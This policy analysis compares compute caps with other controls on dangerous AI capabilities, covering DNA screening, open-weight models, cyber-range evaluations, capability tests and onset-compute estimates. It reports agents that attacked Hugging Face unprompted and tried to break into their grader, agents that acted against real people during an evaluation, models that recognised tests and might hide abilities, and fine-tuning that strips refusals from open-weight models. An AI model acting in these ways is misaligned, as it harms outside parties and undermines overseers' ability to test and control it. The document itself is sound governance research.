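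Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. This is appealing for open-weight models because users can strip out a trained habit of refusing more easily than they can restore missing knowledge. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues found that small language models trained on filtered text resisted considerable efforts to teach them the missing material, although they could still use it if someone included it in the prompt. Filtering is evidently not yet standard even for open-weight models, where it would help most. Reflection AI says its filters for Beam removed personal data and sexual content, and it leaves filters for specific harms to future models.

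Screening DNA orders works whether or not the attacker used AI. Suppliers compare each order with databases of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes rules that the US government issued on 5 November 2026. The rules require anyone with federal funding for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, who must screen orders with software that a federal agency has verified. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory may run only jobs that verified software has authorised. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

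The US rules on screening synthetic DNA take full effect in October 2027 and exempt privately funded buyers. DNA screening also does not guard against chemical weapons. Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the rules but thinks determined attackers could find ways around them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University warns in the same article that they apply only in the United States and do not cover other methods of altering pathogens. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects some foreign suppliers to adopt American rules to keep access to the US market, and finds similar initiatives in Britain, the EU and New Zealand.

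AI could also make screening less effective. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads a DNA supplier, notes that current systems look for resemblance to known threats and may miss a sequence that AI has redesigned. He wants better screening and a law requiring all suppliers to screen.

Screening is still much more practical than a compute cap. It applies to a fairly small industry, much of which supports regulation, and forbids almost no useful work. The Biological Weapons Convention already bans the weapons, so governments would not have to agree on a new goal. States that have not yet made screening compulsory would struggle to justify limiting AI training first.

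### Open-weight models

The weak point of the alternatives is that safeguards protect only models that stay on their developers' computers. RAND's researchers found that open-weight models were about as capable as frontier ones and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". Removing them would often be unnecessary. When Reflection AI put 398 high-risk biology requests to 13 open-weight models, ten refused 36% or fewer, and the highest refusal rate was 77%.

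Strictly, this is a reason to forbid publishing such models rather than training them. A state could let companies train large models if they kept the parameters secure and supervised access, which would preserve most of the medical benefit. But as with replication, this works only while nobody steals or publishes the parameters. Open-weight developers have followed the leading companies closely, so a capability found only in closed models this year may be available to download next year. The more often this happens, the stronger the case for restricting training.

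More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged governments in July 2026 not to prohibit open-weight models, arguing partly that people defending against attacks need them, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Their main example is cybersecurity, but the argument applies less well to biology, where developing and distributing a vaccine can take far longer than repairing software.

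Reflection AI defends releasing Beam by arguing that it adds no material risk beyond what comparable open-weight models already pose. This test is sensible for a single release, but applying it to every release could let the danger grow without limit, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Thirteen companies could each take a small, defensible step and end up with a model that none of them would have published at the start. A fixed compute limit would stop developers from reaching that point through ever larger training runs, but it would not affect small biological models like Evo 1.

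## The case for stopping offensive cyber capability

A capable model could carry out an attack on a computer network alone, because the attack takes place entirely on computers. Novices who use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon still have to handle the cells or chemicals themselves. Offensive cyber capability is therefore easier to test than a model's ability to help with such weapons, and recent tests show it growing very quickly.

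Many safeguards against other AI dangers depend on secure computers. Developers store model parameters on servers, DNA suppliers screen orders with software, and inspectors under a compute treaty would rely partly on data from chips and data centres. An attacker who could break into these systems might steal a model, get a dangerous order past the screening or conceal a training run. Supporters of a cap can therefore argue that a treaty should stop offensive cyber capability first, because it might defeat the defences against the other dangers. The organisations that run these safeguards are probably better protected than most, so the argument depends on whether AI can break into well-defended systems.

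### From single tasks to whole attacks

AISI's simpler cyber tests are self-contained puzzles in which a model must find and exploit one weakness. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

Real attacks involve many steps, so AISI also builds simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In "The Last Ones", the attacker must complete 32 steps to take over a small company's network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and it averaged 22 steps across ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The table shows how often models completed each range.

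| Range | AISI's report | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
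| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview's rise from three successes to six could be chance, because each figure comes from only ten attempts. The first two ranges were also easy targets, since nobody was defending them and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

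Zero Energy is much harder. AISI spent five months building it, with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. The run counts in the table come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

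The test still left out much of what protects a real company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models ran without their usual safeguards, that no security team was watching, and that AISI had turned off one of Windows's built-in protections because it worked badly with the simulation. A set-up error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models' behaviour suggested they could do more than the test measured.

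The NCSC's Peter Haigh says the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that Zero Energy may be more secure than many of those networks.

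### How fast the ability is growing

AISI also measures cyber tasks by how long a human expert would need to do them, and estimates the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 AISI's estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the length by about 2.8 and the faster rate by almost 6. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

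The February estimate does not depend on any single model, since leaving one out changes it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's tests on software tasks imply a similar rate. But AISI can no longer measure the best models well. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text it could process.

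This evidence does not prove that cyber capability has grown faster than every other dangerous capability. In biology, AISI compares models' scores on written questions with those of specialists, who average 38%. Those scores cannot exceed 100%, while the length of the cyber tasks models can complete can keep doubling, so the two growth rates are not comparable. The better argument for putting cyber first is that its tests are much closer to the real harm. A model that takes over a simulated network has done most of what an attacker needs to do, while answering a virology question is still far from making a virus.

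Real attacks appear to be increasing too. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Recent targets include the Canadian government, the European Commission and the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, some of whose online services were down for days. But reports can also increase because victims get better at recognising AI's involvement, and "AI-assisted" covers anything from a better phishing email to an attack that AI ran from start to finish.

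### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cyber capability in February 2026. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the next level, "Critical". On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached Critical.

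Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model counts as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The framework requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical model.

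OpenAI based its decision partly on experts' tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, in which Astra found unknown flaws and built working attacks. Irregular, an outside company that worked with OpenAI, was more cautious in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. But Irregular's difficulty ratings are only a rough guide, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the challenges rated hard than on those rated easy.

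The two assessments may be using "hardened" differently. If a treaty used such a word to define its target capability, states could disagree about whether a model had that capability even if they had the same test results.

Irregular also found that Astra was hardly better at evasion than its predecessor, with a success rate of 52% compared with 51%. Astra may therefore add less risk for closely monitored networks than the other results suggest.

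### The same skill repairs systems

A model that can find weaknesses for attackers can also find them for defenders. Mythos Preview has already found thousands of serious weaknesses, according to NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used frontier models to examine a test copy of their research platform. They found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. A cap that prevented models from getting better at attacks would also prevent them from getting better at this defensive work.

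Getting a new model first matters so much in cybersecurity because it lets defenders search their own systems and make repairs before attackers have anything comparable. Defenders also know how their systems work, can test them openly and can disconnect a machine that looks compromised, but an attacker needs only one unrepaired weakness.

AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes joint work with the NCSC on using AI to strengthen systems, detect intrusions and automate the response. The agencies hope this will preserve an advantage for defenders. But in its assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC expects a divide between systems that keep pace with AI and a large proportion that become more vulnerable. If so, AI could make a well-run bank safer and a small hospital easier to attack.

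Many victims of cyberattacks do not need a better way to find weaknesses in their systems. According to the NCSC's annual report, as summarised in ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. The energy sector still has old systems that were not designed to connect to the internet. The NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years.

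Governments also want offensive cyber tools for themselves. In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), Booz Allen, a contractor with a commercial interest in the subject, urges the United States to achieve "cyber overmatch".

### Stopping growth or going back

Leading models already appear to have offensive cyber capability, which is the main difficulty with this target. A cap could stop the capability from growing, or states could try to remove it by withdrawing the models that have it.

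Stopping further growth might still be worthwhile. If Irregular is right that the best-defended systems are still out of reach, a cap could help keep them there, including some that other AI safeguards depend on. But existing models can do more when they are run with more computation. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and finds that each tenfold increase in the computation used to run a model added roughly the same amount to its performance, with no sign of levelling off. Developers can also release improved versions of existing models, so the treaty would need to limit post-training as well.

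Developers can withdraw dangerous models as long as they keep the parameters secure. This option may not last long, because open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, according to AISI. Withdrawal would also take the best tools away from defenders, while attackers would keep any open-weight models they already had.

Under either plan, officials would have to guess where to set the cap unless they had a reliable figure for Astra's training compute.

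### Restricted access

Developers have responded to the danger mainly by limiting who can use these abilities. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced cyber capabilities first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. The general version refuses harmful cyber requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around these refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Because an attacker can try repeatedly, the remaining 8.5% would be a serious gap if refusals were the only protection, but OpenAI also monitors accounts and blocks suspicious activity.

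These safeguards also hinder legitimate users. OpenAI has warned that they may slow or stop harmless tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

Restricted access looks better than a cap for preventing misuse of a closed model, because defenders can still use the model to repair systems. As with biological weapons, restricting access helps much less if someone steals the parameters or another developer publishes an equally capable model.

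Restricted access also does not prevent accidents before release. In August, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents acted against real people during an evaluation, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI evidently agrees that controls on release are not enough. That summer it paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back a large reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, when new security measures were in place. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites an earlier incident with its agents and early evidence that Astra might be Critical. The pause resembled a temporary cap, except that OpenAI imposed it on itself and decided when to end it.

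### Time for defenders

Supporters can reply that a cap need not be permanent. If it slowed the growth of attackers' abilities for a year or two, organisations could repair their systems or replace those they cannot repair. AISI wrote in May of a "critical window to build resilience", though it was not proposing a cap. A cap would prevent only some of the growth that AISI has measured, because existing models would keep improving.

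A cap would give defenders more time, which would help them if their main problem is repairing weaknesses, because even a perfect list of weaknesses is of little use to an organisation that takes months to act on it. But a cap could hurt defenders who mainly struggle to find weaknesses, by delaying better tools.

For many organisations, repairs do seem to be the problem. Haigh advises them to deal with weaknesses within hours rather than days and to disconnect old systems they cannot maintain, and he acknowledges that this advice is not new. But organisations that have ignored it for years might waste the extra time too. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* attributes British organisations' exposure to "tech on the cheap".

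States could check whether a temporary cap was working by measuring whether, compared with before the cap, organisations installed security patches faster, fewer internet-connected systems had known weaknesses, and companies detected intrusions sooner.

A more direct test would run the same AI model against a sample of real networks, with their owners' permission, at the start of the cap and again a year later. If the model succeeded less often the second time, the defences would have improved. Testers should also repeat the test with the best software and computing budget available at the time, since attackers would use them too. If attackers' methods improved more than defences did, the cap would have given defenders time without making them safer.

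A fall in reported attacks would be weaker evidence, because attackers may change targets and victims may keep quiet. A planned British law that would require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours should make the figures more reliable. States would need to take baseline measurements before the cap began so that they could judge its effect when deciding whether to extend it.

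## The case for letting capability tests decide, not a fixed cap

Some researchers think training compute should determine only which models get tested, and the test results should determine whether a developer may continue training a model or release it. They would not write any single capability into a ban on training. One treaty could then stop a model that is good at breaking into networks and another that helps people make weapons, while allowing a third that took just as much compute but turned out to be harmless.

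### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe compute as a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and an even cruder one for its risks, so they would not use it alone to decide which precautions a model needs. Capability tests suit that decision better, but nobody can run them before a model exists. Heim and Koessler therefore use compute as an "initial filter", with a trigger threshold instead of a cap. Regulators may also impose precautions based on compute alone, as long as they can lift any that prove unnecessary.

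The same year, AI researcher Sara Hooker questioned whether compute tracks risk and warned that a compute threshold could soon become obsolete. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, cite her for the point that scaling laws are observed patterns, not laws of nature. Heim and Koessler accept that she raises real difficulties but reply that she misjudges what thresholds are for.

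Their reply works for harmless models above the threshold, since a test can clear them, but not for dangerous models below it, which nobody would test. That second problem has become worse since 2024. Heim and Koessler recommended leaving post-training out of the count, partly because it usually used about 1% as much compute as pretraining. Post-training for Reflection AI's Beam, in 2026, may have used as much compute as pretraining. Even if both were counted, a filter at the EU's threshold would miss Beam, although Beam outscores virologists on virology questions.

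Regulators could set the filter lower, which would restrict harmless models much less than lowering a cap would. A filter at 10^24 FLOP would catch Beam but still miss small specialised models such as Evo 1, which would need their own filter.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty built on such a filter, under which training above the threshold stays legal unless auditors find an unacceptable risk. National AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AISI, would set and revise the threshold. Earlier proposals for international agreements start regulation anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Ideally, the treaty's rules would cover both military and civilian developers, with no exemption for an international laboratory.

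Once a developer crosses the threshold, an institute or another public body tests the model periodically during development. The testers get more access than ordinary users, and may inspect the model's parameters and internal calculations or retrain it to see what others could make it do. Accredited private firms can audit the developer's security and risk management, and cloud companies report how much compute their customers use. If an institute determines that a model poses an unacceptable risk, whether from misuse, loss of control or some other malfunction, the member states must make sure its development pauses.

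Scholefield and colleagues are less clear about what should happen when the evidence is inconclusive. They write that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but they require a pause only when an institute finds that it does. Many cases could fall between these two conditions, because nobody yet knows how to design tests that reliably cover every danger. AISI has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe. If doubt were enough to stop a model, the threshold could work much like a cap, possibly a very low one. Otherwise, developers could continue with models that nobody understood well.

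People who favour testing disagree about whether tests should prove that a model is dangerous or that it is safe. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Luca Righetti expects governments to demand proof of danger before they intervene, so he wants tests that would convince anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether novices could make a biological weapon. Miotti and Akash Wasil would make developers prove that their models are safe, as other high-risk industries must, though they concede that nobody can yet show how a model reaches its conclusions.

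States would also have to trust each other's testers. A testing institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country, so the United States might have to accept a Chinese body's report on a Chinese model, and vice versa. Under a compute cap, states would only have to agree on how much computation had taken place.

### A list of tripwires

An institute that has to judge "unacceptable risk" still needs to know which abilities to look for. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) suggests six "tripwires", capabilities that should trigger strong and possibly costly precautions. A company or government commits in advance to require certain safeguards for any model that has one of these capabilities, and to delay release or further development if the safeguards are not in place.

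Karnofsky looked for capabilities that might appear fairly soon and would be hard to make safe quickly. They also had to carry at least a substantial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion, or a smaller but real chance of one costing more than $100 billion.

| Tripwire | The most demanding test |
|---|---|
| Guiding a non-expert through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt safe laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, with and without the model |
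| Raising the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states to the level of top experts | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that normally require the best specialists |
| Raising such states' cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services | Cyber specialists use the model to attack organisations that have agreed to take part |
| Finding or exploiting valuable software flaws dramatically faster | Researchers measure whether the model speeds up their own searches |
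| Making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective | Persuasion experts try to beat the lowest known cost per changed vote |
| Automating AI research or dramatically accelerating it | The model attempts real research tasks, and developers watch for faster overall progress |

Karnofsky uses the term "limit evals" for the most demanding tests that people could in principle run within a year or so. Tests that are easier to run can come first. A model that cannot answer basic questions about viruses is unlikely to guide a novice through laboratory work, so nobody needs to run a laboratory trial. A model that passes a limit eval might still be harmless in the real world, but no practical test would remain to show this, so Karnofsky would treat it as dangerous.

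A list of dangerous capabilities lets governments respond to each danger separately, which a compute cap cannot do. A model that can help with weapons might need reliable refusals and very secure parameters, while one that can automate research might also require international coordination and a way to detect AI systems that seek power for themselves. For persuasion, Karnofsky thinks the best response might sometimes be to let everyone use the model, so that people who break the rules gain no advantage.

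However, a tripwire works only for dangers that someone has thought of, while a cap can also prevent unforeseen ones that depend on large training runs. Karnofsky's list includes neither superintelligence nor autonomous replication. He mostly considers abilities similar to those of human experts, and he treats automated research as an early warning of broader dangers. He calls the list a sketch, and it relies on rough damage estimates that nobody had yet published in depth. He also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through the marriage.

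### Amodei's proposal to pace development

During 2026, Dario Amodei moved from asking for tests before release towards limits on training itself. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed requiring outside tests of models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three grow faster. The proposal would let the government block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

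In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must also slow the rate at which their models improve. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment.

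Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. They would report incidents and help assess finished models and the training process. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic committed to this step on its own, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The later steps are coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments.

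In September Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", but in November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation, one of which would allow a halt. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the authorities could block training as well as release if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without matching safeguards. Another principle would make developers wait, possibly 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to build its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

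A power to block training is close to a cap, except that the limit depends on capabilities and safeguards instead of FLOP. Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. His company also earns its money from the models a pause would delay. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Greg Casar, a member of Congress who has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, replied that slowing down is not enough. US legislation on AI has largely stalled, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

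thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the tests but doubts that they would restrain a company that wanted to get around them. The major companies already test their models before release, and any of them could write a risk report that satisfied the law without taking the exercise seriously. The blogger also believes that evaluators have not received the full access they were promised, because companies want to protect their trade secrets. Inspectors enforcing a compute cap would need access too, but they would depend less on a company's cooperation in interpreting what they found.

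### Tests come after the model exists

Supporters of a fixed cap object that a test can reveal a danger only after the dangerous model exists. Someone could then steal the model's parameters, and its developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it, giving the developer a strong reason to dispute the result. Testing AI agents can itself cause harm, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

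This objection is more serious for some capabilities than for others. A model that could help someone make a pathogen does no damage while its developer keeps it secure, so testing it before release is soon enough. A model that could escape or rapidly improve its successors is already dangerous inside the company, so a power to block only its release would come too late. Amodei's waiting period would help with such a model only if evaluators could finish their work before the period ended, and demanding tests can take a long time. Active Site's eight-week laboratory trial would barely fit into 60 days and lasted four times as long as Anthropic's planned wait.

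Tests can also understate what a model can do. Scholefield and colleagues note that changing the prompts can greatly affect a model's score. Some developers say they can get better results from their own models than outsiders can, but they have an interest in finding no danger. Even an accurate result can go out of date, because people keep improving a model after its release. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Regulators would therefore have to retest approved models, though a second test would come too late for open-weight models.

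A model may also behave differently during a test, as some did in RepliBench when they noticed they were in a simulation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to break into the program that graded them. A model that could recognise a test might deliberately hide an ability if it had learned that high scores led to restrictions, though neither case proves that a model did this. Such hiding would not matter under a compute cap, because a model cannot change how many FLOP its training took.

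But a cap still depends on tests. To set it, officials have to estimate which capabilities appear at each level of compute, and much of their evidence comes from tests of earlier models. If those tests understated the danger, the cap could be too high.

### Testing during training

Testing during training is the best answer to the objection that tests come too late. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so auditors could test each copy and stop the run when the results came close to a tripwire. The model would then be only slightly past the warning level, whereas a test at the end might find it far beyond that level. Early copies might also be worse at recognising tests, and a sudden fall in scores from one copy to the next would give auditors a reason to look more closely.

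An unfinished copy has not been through post-training, so it may fail at tasks the finished model could do. Auditors could reduce this problem by giving each copy some post-training before testing it, but this would take time and might still miss abilities that only full post-training brings out.

The most convincing tests may also take longer than the training. Going by Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, 200,000 H100s could complete a run of that size in about 51 days. A laboratory trial like Active Site's would outlast such a run even if it started on the first day. Auditors would have to pause the run for weeks or rely on less informative written questions. Cyber tests are much faster. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed less than a day for AISI's hardest network, so auditors could repeat that test many times during training. Testing during training is therefore a better substitute for a compute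 cap when the danger is offensive cyber capability than when it is help with biological weapons.

A treaty could also combine tests with a cap. Tolga Bilge's proposal, which Scholefield and colleagues review, would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10^23 FLOP and would forbid all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A treaty could instead set the cap slightly above the training compute of the largest model that has passed its tests, and raise it when a larger one passes. Auditors would then never have to judge a model trained with far more compute than any they had examined, although a better training method could still produce a larger jump in ability than they expected.

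## What compute level each capability implies

Whether a treaty relies on tests or on a fixed limit, its drafters need some idea of each capability's onset level, the training compute at which it first appears, given the algorithms and data of a stated date. To measure an onset level properly, researchers would have to train models of many sizes with the best current methods and test each one. Nobody appears to have done this for any of the five targets, but published test results allow a rough estimate for some of them.

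The estimate starts with a test that stands in for the capability and a score that counts as a pass. Among tested models whose training compute is known, an analyst then finds the one with the most compute that fails and the one with the least that passes. If these were trained with 2 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^24 FLOP respectively, the capability probably appears between those two levels.

The upper end of such a range is much more certain than the lower end. If a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP passes, that much compute is enough. Another developer with better data might still succeed with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, even if one developer's model failed at that level.

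### Estimating compute from published figures

Most closed models are no use for this method because their developers keep the training compute secret. Developers of open-weight models often publish the number of active parameters and training tokens, so anyone can apply the usual formula. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens:

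6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The GLM-5 Team's *GLM-5* (2026) gives 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens for a model from Zhipu AI, a Chinese company now called Z.ai. These figures imply about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining compute. Neither this estimate nor the one for V4-Pro includes post-training. V4-Pro's pretraining alone is only 3% below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so even a little post-training would take the total past it.

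Government testers examined GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. Its training used at least 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP in total, assuming it is GLM-5 with further training, which seems likely.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 a month later. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), it has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them per token. Without a figure for its training tokens, one can only guess at its training compute. If it was trained on as much text as V4-Pro, its pretraining took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and if on half as much, about 1.0 × 10^25.

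The training compute of gpt-oss-120b has to be estimated from the hardware used. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training took 2.1 million H100-hours, or 7.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, the total is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP at the usual 16-bit precision, or 6 × 10^24 at 8-bit precision, which doubles the peak speed. MIRI's figure of about 5 × 10^24 is within that range.

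The parameter formula provides a check on this estimate. The model has 5.1 billion active parameters, so 5 × 10^24 FLOP would correspond to about 160 trillion tokens, five times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. OpenAI says only that it trained the model on "trillions" of tokens. Either OpenAI used an unusually large amount of text or the H100-hours include some post-training. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

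### Biology tests on gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested what an attacker could turn the model into, because it could not withdraw the model after publishing its parameters. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attackers are a skilled group who have millions of dollars' worth of computing time and can retrain the model but cannot build one like it from scratch.

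They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals almost to zero without making it less capable. They then gave it a web browser and trained it by reinforcement learning on biology problems. In some of these problems, gpt-oss had to find errors that OpenAI's o3 model had inserted into laboratory protocols.

Whether the retrained model passed depends on the test and the pass mark. The table compares its results with those of human experts.

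| Test | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing answers to virology problems | Average human score, 40% | Pass |
| Choosing answers that need practical experience | Score that beats 80% of experts, 63% | Pass |
| The same test | The answer most experts chose, 80% | Fail |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Median expert, 42% | Fail |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | Score that beats 80% of experts, 36.4% | Fail |

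If the test is multiple-choice virology, about 5 × 10^24 FLOP was therefore enough in 2025. But if the test is finding errors in laboratory protocols as well as a typical expert does, the same training run is evidence that 5 × 10^24 FLOP was not enough. An onset level is mostly uninformative unless it is given with the test used to define it.

OpenAI's own threshold was its "High" level for help to novices. Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3 because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on the practical-experience test but did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. An internal OpenAI safety group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High even after retraining.

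OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and halved its use of several other biology datasets, but these cuts probably contributed little to the model's failure. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similarly capable model whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way, and the two did about equally well on biology. The researchers accept that restoring the filtered documents might still help an attacker.

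Reflection AI's Beam, from 2026, is a clearer success. It outscored virologists on written questions and was trained with about 3 to 7 × 10^24 FLOP, depending on how much compute its reinforcement learning added. However, no model with known training compute has been shown to help novices in a laboratory. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as High capability in 2025 but has published no compute figure for it.

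### Cyber tests and the open-weight lag

In 2026 the British and American governments both compared open-weight models with closed ones. The results help estimate the compute level at which a capability appears, because training compute is roughly known for the open-weight models but secret for the closed ones. If an open-weight model matches a closed one, the open-weight model's compute was enough for that level of ability.

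AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

On "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, so it was almost seven months behind. AISI estimates from these comparisons that open-weight models trail by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

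By June 2026, about 7 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining, plus an unknown amount of post-training, was enough to match Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks. Anthropic may have used far more for Opus 4.6, but that would not change the upper limit on the compute needed.

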